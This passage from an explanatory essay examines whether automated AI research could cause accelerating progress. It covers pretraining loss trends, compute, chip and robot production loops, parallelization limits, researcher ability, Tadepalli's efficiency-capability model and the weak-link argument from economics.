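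The contrast is partly due to slow progress in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss had fallen by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as it falls in half a year at the 2026 rate. OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly, then stalled, then improved quickly again.

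Researchers at OpenAI may have ended the stall without much help from AI. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration began around the time of a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described as the result of two years of research. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human discoveries and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is certain.

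The measurements may also be unreliable. The sample of code was small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the score. That change came well before 2026, so it can't explain the recent fall by itself. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss also leaves out much of AI's progress. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same loss,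 capability still rose about half as fast (35% to 75%) as it did among the best downloadable models.

The loss figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from AI. If AI mainly helped with reinforcement learning, the figures would leave out its contribution. If people and extra chips produced most of the fall in loss, treating that fall as evidence of a software loop would exaggerate AI's role. The figures also can't show whether r is above 1 with a fixed supply of chips, because OpenAI's supply was not fixed. Pachocki wrote that a burst of advances in pretraining, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027, which suggests he didn't think it had already happened.

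### Anthropic's faster progress

In a report on Anthropic, also from November 2026, METR tried to identify AI's contribution more directly. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, although its training compute was not growing any faster. METR guessed that AI was the main cause.

This counts against the most extreme form of the compute objection, in which extra thinking barely helps unless the number of chips also grows faster. Davidson finds a milder form more plausible, in which a shortage of chips limits the speed-up to several times the present pace. A twofold speed-up doesn't count against this form because it is too small to reveal such a limit. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months but was not confident. Anthropic removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks from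 the published report.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may simply have gained from the same technique a year later. If AI assistance had added a second speed-up on top of the first, the leading models should have been improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they were not.

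Davidson argues that even people who doubt that AI contributed much to the speed-up should take it as some evidence for a stronger loop. If AI did not add much research effort, and other inputs did not grow much faster, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which points to a higher r. This argument is less convincing if most of the gain came from reasoning training, because a single very productive discovery can speed up progress for a while without making the next one easier to find.

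## What chips, energy and robots add to the loop

Even if software could improve itself for a while on a fixed stock of chips, a continuing loop would eventually need more chips and electricity. Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that can print the most powerful ones. Artificial researchers could do the design work at all three companies on a computer, but people or robots would still have to build the factories, assemble the printing machines, connect the power stations and handle samples in laboratories.

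### How far the existing chips could go

Trammell and Korinek's figure of 10 million artificial researchers roughly indicates how much research could happen without building more chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI chips could together perform about 3.9 × 10^21 computations a second at the end of 2024. At its recent growth rate, that total would have reached about 10^22 by early 2026, or 10^15 for each of the 10 million researchers.

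The calculation assumes that the software is as efficient as a brain and that every chip does research at full speed all the time. The estimate for the brain, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is also very uncertain. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* uses the same estimate and notes that the plausible range spans four powers of ten. If the estimate is in the middle of that range, the chips could have run from 100,000 to 1 billion researchers.

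The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a count that includes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia. Their combined computing power matched that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, each of which performs roughly as many computations a second as Carlsmith estimates a brain does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so companies must have added the equivalent of about 10 million H100s that year. If they added 2.5 times as much in 2026, the total would reach about 40 million by the end of the year.

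The next table shows what different numbers of artificial researchers could achieve in ten years alongside 10 million human ones. It uses the research equation with λ = 1 and β = 3 and holds the number of researchers constant.

| Artificial researchers | Technology after ten years, compared with today |
|---|---|
| None | 1.12 times |
| 10 million | 1.21 times |
| 40 million | 1.43 times |
| 170 million | 2.00 times |
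| 1 billion | 3.43 times |

Doubling the level of technology in a decade would therefore take about 130 million more artificial researchers than the chips of late 2026 could run. Epoch AI estimates that one large data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses up to 1.1 gigawatts of electricity and cost $35 billion. Running the additional researchers would take about 185 data centres like it, which would cost $6.5 trillion and need about 200 gigawatts, roughly 40 times as much power as New York City uses.

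Better software could make most of this construction unnecessary. If the number of researchers that the same chips could run tripled each year, 40 million would become 170 million in about 16 months. So whether chips soon limit automated research depends largely on whether the software loop keeps working. Companies could also buy many more chips before the wider economy limited them. Trammell and Korinek note that information-processing equipment of all kinds accounts for less than 2% of American output. They think building chips would require a growing supply of "hands" only in the very long run.

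### Better chips and more chips

AI could increase the supply of computing power in two ways. In the *chip-technology loop*, it designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the *chip-production loop*, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and power stations they need.

| Loop | What AI does | What the loop still needs | How long one turn takes |
|---|---|---|---|
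| Software | Writes better algorithms | Chips that already exist | Days to months |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chipmaking machines | Factories that can make the new designs | Probably a year or more |
| Chip production | Directs robots that build chips, factories and power stations | Robots, machine tools, materials and energy | One to two years once industry runs without people, longer at first |

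A better chip design helps only once factories have made many of the chips. Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, provided 3% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips in early 2023, 49% a year later and 77% by the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. That change was unusually fast, came during a surge in demand, and followed years of design work. Even if AI could design a chip in a day, each turn of the loop would probably still take about a year because of manufacturing.

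Both loops also need money. 80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. A chip costs about $2 an hour to run, so one that did the work of a skilled office worker could earn many times its cost. But 80,000 Hours expects this to stop if AI never has robots to direct, because once everyone has as much advice and analysis as they can use, another chip would earn less than it costs.

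### Forethought's odds

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates the chance that each loop would make AI progress accelerate. It bases these estimates on r, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

| Loops that AI has fully automated | Forethought's view of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Around 1 | 50% |
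| Chip technology only | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production only | Above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | The sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | The sum of the three | 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from the historical r of about 5. It lowers this to about 3 because people's thinking makes up perhaps 60% of what goes into chip research, and the rest is equipment and other inputs. It then roughly doubles the figure because better chips can train more capable models as well as run more of them. It reduces r to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and a little further because some experts believe current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

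The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes r equal to 1, and any improvement they make to their own design raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but in the past better mining technology has more than made up for poorer deposits. Although r is probably lower for this loop than for chip technology, Forethought is more confident about it, plausibly because building more of the same machines requires no further breakthroughs.

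If the three loops succeeded or failed independently, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one of the first two would work on its own, and about a 97% chance that at least one of the three would. Forethought's combined figures are lower because the same problem could weaken several loops at once. For example, both chip loops would be weaker if extra computing power stopped making AI more capable.

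Forethought calls this a rough research note. Its probabilities ignore regulation and other human obstacles, and assume that AI has already taken over all the relevant work. The 80% is therefore the chance that progress would accelerate if robots could build chip factories, not the chance that they will learn to do so.

### How fast industry could copy itself

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how quickly a fully automated economy could grow without new technology. Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, making steel takes ore and electricity, making machinery takes steel, and building a factory takes both steel and machinery. Binder combined these tables with data on the equipment each industry owns to calculate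 the fastest the whole economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced.

Binder estimated that physical output would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because Americans have no spare workers for extra factories and so consume about four-fifths of what they produce. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth would hardly slow, because they make up a small part of what the economy has to build.

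But the American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to start growing at this rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition, using electricity and other utilities as the measure of progress because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. With realistic construction delays and rates of saving, utilities take four to five years to double. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Factories in this case run around the clock, which robots would make easier.

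Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave much faster estimates in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. An H100 cost about $30,000, which a professional earning $100 an hour makes in 300 hours. Rapid expansion would make chips more expensive. TSMC had about $100 billion of buildings and equipment and annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it would have to more than double its prices to recover the cost of its factories in one year. Even then, an AI system that could do the professional's work would earn back the price of its chip within months.

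Shulman made similar calculations for robots and energy. The best solar panels already take less than a year to produce as much energy as it took to make them. He expected another tenfold improvement, which could let energy production double every month. He pointed to duckweed and fruit flies as evidence that such speeds are physically possible. Duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in weeks while copying a small brain as well as a body.

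These examples show that the laws of physics allow fast copying, but they don't show that engineers could achieve it with steel and silicon. A short payback time also doesn't guarantee a short doubling time, because to double its output, the solar industry first has to build more panel factories, and it can't do that faster than its suppliers can provide the machines. Binder's estimates are better grounded because they include the suppliers, while Shulman's depend on large advances in technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doublings as short as a week. They describe a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without human help, and eventually machines build things atom by atom.

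Chip production might expand more slowly than the tables suggest. In the discussion below *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, one reader argued that money might not be enough to rapidly expand an industry with such complexity and long delays. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, so the economy could start building more factories earlier, but he admitted that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. Shulman argued that TSMC and ASML expand cautiously because they fear demand will fall, and that they struggle to train enough skilled staff. AI could remove both obstacles by creating enormous demand for chips and supplying the expertise.

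### Energy and materials

The supply of chips was growing quickly in 2026 but not accelerating. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock of chips in early 2026 already needed more than 10 gigawatts of power. If power needs grew as fast as computing power, they would pass 60 gigawatts in two years and 150 in three, though more efficient chips would reduce this. Utilities that take four years to double their capacity could meet this growth for a while, but only because AI still uses a small share of all electricity.

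The ultimate limits are much further away. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. 80,000 Hours cites a calculation by Forethought that 5% of solar energy could run 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. But exponential growth would use up this margin quickly. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would use about a thousand times as much as today after ten years. Shulman expects waste heat to become the hardest limit on Earth, because nuclear or other added power would eventually warm the planet too much. Industry could then expand only by becoming more efficient or moving into space.

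Metals should matter less. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so an economy could pay far more for ore without growing much more slowly. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* estimates that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals would lengthen a doubling time of about 10.6 months by less than two weeks. Oil is scarcer. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal could replace it, but with severe effects on the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

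### Whether research still comes first

The chip-production loop is the most likely to accelerate, but it also depends most on ordinary work such as digging foundations, machining parts, laying cables and driving excavators. If the software loop stalls and better chip designs aren't enough, automated research can't keep speeding up AI until machines can do these jobs too. That would weaken the case for putting research ahead of ordinary jobs. Binder's calculation weakens it further, since it produces explosive growth without any research once robots exist.

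However, the loop doesn't need AI to match humans at every job. As Binder points out, automating construction, manufacturing, mining and energy would be enough for an industrial economy to grow, even if AI couldn't replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

Automated research might also supply the missing robots. Binder argues that the main obstacle is control, not hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work when something intelligent operates them. He expects that AI able to do every remote job could operate them too, because some of those jobs require real-time control and an understanding of physical space. But doing every remote job is much harder than automating research. An AI system that was excellent at mathematics and programming might still be bad at moving a robot's hand, and would first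 have to invent a better controller. Current methods for building controllers rely partly on recordings of people operating robots, which extra researchers can't produce by reasoning alone.

Robot production could start in existing factories. 80,000 Hours notes that American car factories switched to making military planes during the Second World War, and estimates that today's car factories could make 100 million to 1 billion human-sized robots a year. An Epoch AI study of robot parts, cited in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, found that 5 to 15 million robots a year would be plausible by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Shulman suggests that until there were enough robots, people could follow instructions from AI to do the physical parts of jobs they had never trained for. Automated research could therefore bring the robots sooner, but the four to five years that electricity takes to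 double would begin only once machines could do the work.

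## More researchers, faster researchers and better researchers

Estimates that the world's chips could run 10 million or 40 million artificial researchers treat each as equal to one human researcher. The research equation also simplifies, by treating units of research as interchangeable, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace one brilliant one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that greater numbers can make up for lower ability in AI research. If they could, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Enough copies of a weak AI model would also be able to replace a strong one.

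### Three changes to one laboratory

Suppose ten researchers are looking for a better battery. The discovery takes six stages, each needing a new idea that builds on the one before. Each researcher can test one idea a month, and one idea in 20 works. In any month there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten ideas works, so a stage takes about two and a half months on average and the whole discovery takes about 15 months.

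| Laboratory | Chance of completing a stage in one round of tests | Length of a round | Average time to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers | 40% | 1 month | 15.0 months |
| 100 researchers | 99.4% | 1 month | 6.0 months |
| 1,000 researchers | Almost 100% | 1 month | 6.0 months |
| Ten researchers, ten times as fast | 40% | 3 days | 1.5 months |
| Ten researchers with better judgement (one idea in five works) | 89% | 1 month | 6.7 months |

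Having ten times the staff saves nine months, but adding another 900 people saves almost nothing, because six one-month stages done one after another still take six months. Staff who work ten times as fast finish in a tenth of the time, provided the tests speed up as well. If half of each month is spent waiting for tests that run no faster, they need about eight months.

The researchers with better judgement do as well as 43 ordinary ones, so thus far adding more researchers can make up for weaker judgement. But the researchers with better judgement might also find a route with three stages instead of six. They would then finish in 3.4 months, which no number of ordinary researchers could match on the longer route.

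The figures for 100 and 1,000 researchers assume that they all have different ideas. If the 100 were copies of the first ten and tested the same ideas, the discovery would still take 15 months.

### How many researchers can work at once

In the research equation, duplication (a λ below 1) means each extra researcher adds less than the last, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can go. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would still make progress a thousand times as fast.

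In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that at any given time there must be a ceiling on how fast research can progress, however many researchers there are. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting them run many of the tests at once.

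Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing up research and recombining the results "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In Trammell's model, either the supply of researchers or this technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that could change if the number of researchers suddenly exploded.

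There are two main obstacles to using more artificial researchers at once. First, some steps have to wait for earlier ones, as in a training run, where each update to the model depends on the last. Trying every possible model at once wouldn't avoid the wait, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and fit those results together.

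This second part should be easier for artificial researchers than for people. A new copy can start with all the others' knowledge and read their experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects the number of researchers who can usefully work together to increase greatly when machines take over research. But this increase happens only once, and a fast-growing population of artificial researchers could still reach the new limit.

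What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Suppose the first doubling of technology takes a year, and each doubling makes further progress twice as hard but also makes it possible to run four times as many artificial researchers. The table applies Trammell's three cases to this example.

| How fast the tools improve | Useful researchers after each doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | Result |
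|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of researchers grows | 4 times as many | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Explosion, as in the standard model |
| More slowly than that, but faster than technology | 3 times as many | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | Slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | 2 times as many | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No continuing acceleration |

Estimates of r for AI software are therefore less informative than they seem. Trammell's model still requires r to be above 1 for the software loop to accelerate, but it also requires the tools for coordinating research to improve quickly enough. Trammell thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion anyway, but considers the usual evidence incomplete, especially about when it would happen.

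Hardly anyone has measured how the ceiling moves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and then measure how far that size shifts with better coordination tools. Fixing the time and the problem would help separate the effects of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is hard to do with historical data. The results might not carry over to the largest models, though, because groups have to wait much longer for each training run.

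### How quickly the loop can turn

If extra copies add little, an AI company could use its chips to run fewer copies at a higher speed. Speed is also central to Ord's analysis of the conditions under which growth could head towards infinity by a fixed date.

Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that distance. Steps that short can be ignored, but a step in AI research may last months.

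If each step takes a definite amount of time, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite time and the gains from them add up without limit. Huge gains can't make up for steps that stay too long, but if the steps shrink fast enough, the gains don't have to grow.

The table shows how long it would take to complete a given number of turns if the first took a year.

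| Length of each turn | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Half as long as the one before | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years |
| Half as long as the one before, but never less than a week | Just over 2 years | 3.8 years | 21 years |

Only the second loop completes infinitely many turns by a fixed date. But if each turn improved AI by 10%, 100 turns would make it almost 14,000 times as good, and the third loop would complete those 100 turns in less than four years. A minimum generation time would prevent infinite growth but still allow an enormous change.

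Ord traces the idea of a speed-driven loop to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined artificial researchers designing faster computers. Each time they doubled the speed of computers, they would think twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so their speed would become infinite after four years. This loop could run without more researchers or cleverer ones, but factories would have to produce each new generation of chips in half the time of the last, which can't continue for long.

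Ord therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI was shortening each turn of the loop, settle at a very fast but steady rate once the turns could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities. Ord thinks even a simple speed-up could be dangerous, because a tenfold one would fit a decade of progress into each year. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

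Ord also distinguishes a *labour explosion*, in which AI researchers become more numerous or faster but individually no more capable, from an *intelligence explosion*, in which each AI system is more capable than the last. Models such as the one by Davidson and colleagues describe a labour explosion, because better software only lets the same chips do more research.

A labour explosion is in one way a cautious assumption, because the artificial researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But unlimited labour might not be enough for every kind of problem. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that AI might stop improving at other tasks, however efficient it became.

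### What happens to ability when research expands

As the number of human researchers has grown, their average ability has tended to fall. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) uses American earnings data to estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Over that period, the share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, the additional graduates were less able on average, and some of them became researchers.

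Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. Earnings among researchers and other graduates became more spread out as more people went to college, which would happen if the newcomers were less productive. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are weaker than the average researcher. The estimate assumes that this kind of sorting caused the whole increase in the spread of earnings, so it could be wrong if anything else contributed.

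In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compared military aptitude test scores from surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more varied scores, but other workers did not. Patent citations also suggest a decline in ability. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. But this drop could also be because inventors now have more to learn before they can contribute.

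Falling average ability and duplication both make an extra researcher less useful, but they have different causes. As Ekerdt and Wu explain in an earlier draft, average ability falls when a larger *share* of people do research, while duplication gets worse when a larger *number* do. If the population and the number of researchers both doubled, average ability would stay the same. The fall in ability is therefore temporary and ends once the share stops rising.

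Allowing for the fall in researchers' ability raises r. In the November 2024 version, technology grows by 1.5% a year and the number of researchers by 2.6%, which makes r about 0.58. A 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so total research ability grew by only about 1.4% a year. That makes r about 1.08, or 1.85 times as high.

Trammell and Korinek instead report the result as an increase from Bloom and colleagues' 1/3 to about 3/5, which is roughly 1/3 multiplied by 1.85. But the correction subtracts a fixed amount from the yearly growth of research effort, so it makes less difference when effort grows faster, as it does in Bloom and colleagues' figures.

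| Method | r before the correction | r after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ekerdt and Wu's own figures | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Bloom and colleagues' r, multiplied by 1.85 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Bloom and colleagues' figures, less 1.2 points a year | 0.32 | 0.42 |

At 0.42 or 0.6, automating research alone would raise economic growth but not make it keep accelerating. At 1.08, growth would accelerate, though very slowly at first. The size of the correction is also uncertain. The earlier draft put the fall in ability at 60%, which made predicted long-run growth 2.6 times as high instead of 1.85 times. The direction is clearer, because if Ekerdt and Wu are right that ability fell, historical data make extra researchers look less useful than they would be if each newcomer were as good as the existing ones.

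### Copies of the best researcher

The millionth copy of an AI model is as capable as the first, so an AI company can use its best model for every research job. Its AI researchers also presumably won't leave to start competing firms, which Trammell thinks could help technology develop much faster.

Companies can also spend more on each AI researcher instead of adding more of them. A human laboratory can grow only by hiring more people, whose separate brains communicate slowly. Trammell and Korinek suggest that extra chips could instead support larger, well-integrated systems. In that case, the returns to research spending might diminish more slowly than they do with people, or even increase.

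However, copies of a model share its blind spots. Trammell imagines that every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is as clever as Einstein in every sense. Even so, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it.

A standard result in statistics shows how severe this could be. Suppose researchers each estimate how promising a project is and average their estimates. If their errors are unrelated, a hundred researchers are far more accurate than ten. If the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred are only about as accurate as nine independent researchers, and even a million can't do better than ten. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two independent researchers. The problem mainly affects judgement and the search for new ideas. It doesn't stop a million copies from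 getting a million different experiments done.

Trammell considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today but expects companies to overcome it eventually. They can retrain a neural network far more easily than anyone can change a human brain, and they could let copies learn from different experiences. A team of AI systems might then become more varied than a human team of the same size.

AI might also become better than any person at choosing what to work on. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls this ability "research taste" and gives it a prominent part in its forecasts. In the battery laboratory, better taste would mean that one idea in five works instead of one in 20, or that the researchers find the shorter route. Research can then speed up without more researchers or faster thinking. People develop this judgement over a career, but Trammell notes that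 AI systems could improve theirs much faster.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's model treats research as a list of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do, instead of treating researchers as interchangeable. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. The model holds the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed.

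The next table shows how much research gets done, compared with people working without AI. It uses Tadepalli's main assumption about how easily one task can replace another, a σ of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies 10 times as much labour as people | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 times | 5.5 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 68 times | 207 times |
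| 99% | 11 times | 101 times | 959 times |

If AI can do only half the research tasks, making it a hundred times as efficient hardly helps, because people can't do the other half fast enough to keep up. If AI supplies only ten times as much labour as people, raising its share of the tasks from 90% to 99% doesn't help either, because the same labour is spread over more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

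Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that, like r, must be above 1. For efficiency, the central estimate is that the work AI systems do per chip grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. These estimates give a return of 3.45, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research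 effort raises the limit set by the remaining human tasks about 11-fold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return to capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1, so progress accelerates | | | 49% |

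Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and the data are too poor to make it precise. A firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

Efficiency is also the least certain input. One estimate, based on falling prices for running openly available models, implies that the work AI does per chip grows 3.2-fold each year after allowing for better hardware. Another, based only on improvements that help models of every size, puts the gain at about 9% a year. Used alone, the first would make the return 1.36 and the second 0.1. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, none accelerate, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

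The central estimate also depends on counting only staff as research effort. If chips are counted too, and the combined effort grows threefold a year as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.84 and progress doesn't accelerate.

The estimate for capability has a different weakness. Ord points out that AI could reach an infinite time horizon by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, while still lacking creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. If AI research needs skills that METR's tasks don't cover, a growing time horizon overstates how much of the research AI can take over.

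Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it would if experiments slowed the research. If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore can't describe an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which might not need such rapid gains in efficiency.

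## Tasks that stay slow: the weak-link objection

In Tadepalli's model, AI that can do only half of all research tasks can never speed up research more than about sixfold, however efficient it becomes. The general form of this limit comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019). The paper starts from an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, its products become cheap and its share of the economy often shrinks, as has happened with farming and manufacturing. Spending shifts to work that improves slowly, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

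Michael Kremer, who also wrote the study of world population, named his 1993 theory of such weak links after the O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, these rubber seals turned brittle in cold weather and destroyed the whole craft, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

### What infinite software would be worth

Charles Jones's favourite example is software, which accounts for about 2% of the American economy. In a talk in May 2026, he said that an infinite supply of software would make the country just 2% richer.

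The reasoning is easiest to follow with a single job that takes 100 hours, two of which go on tasks that software does. If software did those tasks instantly, the job would still take 98 hours, and people could complete about 2% more jobs. For the economy, Jones and Tonetti use the formula

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that goes to the tasks machines can now do without limit, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The 100-hour job corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

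| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.9% richer | 2% richer | 6% richer | no limit |
| All cognitive work (a third of the economy) | 19% richer | 50% richer | 3.4 times as rich | no limit |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times as rich | 20 times as rich | 8,000 times as rich | no limit |

The result for cognitive work is more striking, because it means AI could do every office job perfectly and at no cost, yet raise output by only 19%. Conversable Economist reports the same figure from Jones's published essay, but for cognitive labour that makes up half of the economy's inputs. A 19% gain with that share would fit a σ of 0.2.

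The evidence that σ is below 1 comes partly from computers. People on average have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers of the early 1970s had. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown. They use a σ of 0.3, the average in a survey of many studies of how easily capital replaces labour.

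The software example covers only the tasks software does today and holds everything else constant. If better software could also drive lorries or design drugs, s would be much larger than 2%. The example is therefore a good reason not to expect much from cheap programming alone, but it does not limit what AI could do by taking over new tasks.

### Weak links inside research

Research is also a set of tasks, so the same reasoning applies. Aghion and colleagues found that if AI takes over some research tasks and then stops, progress speeds up only temporarily, as it does after a one-off increase in the number of researchers. If AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the gain lasts, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With a σ of 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number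 of researchers by about 4% a year, so growth could continue without more people. In their model, growth explodes only if AI takes over every task or σ is at least 1.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applied the weak-link argument to a laboratory with a fixed budget. He found that a small improvement in its machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of the budget. If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on machines, making them 10% better speeds up its research by about 2%. As the machines improve, their share of the budget falls, and each further improvement helps less.

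His formula also implies a ceiling. Suppose AI takes over some share of the research tasks at the same cost as people, then becomes infinitely good at them.

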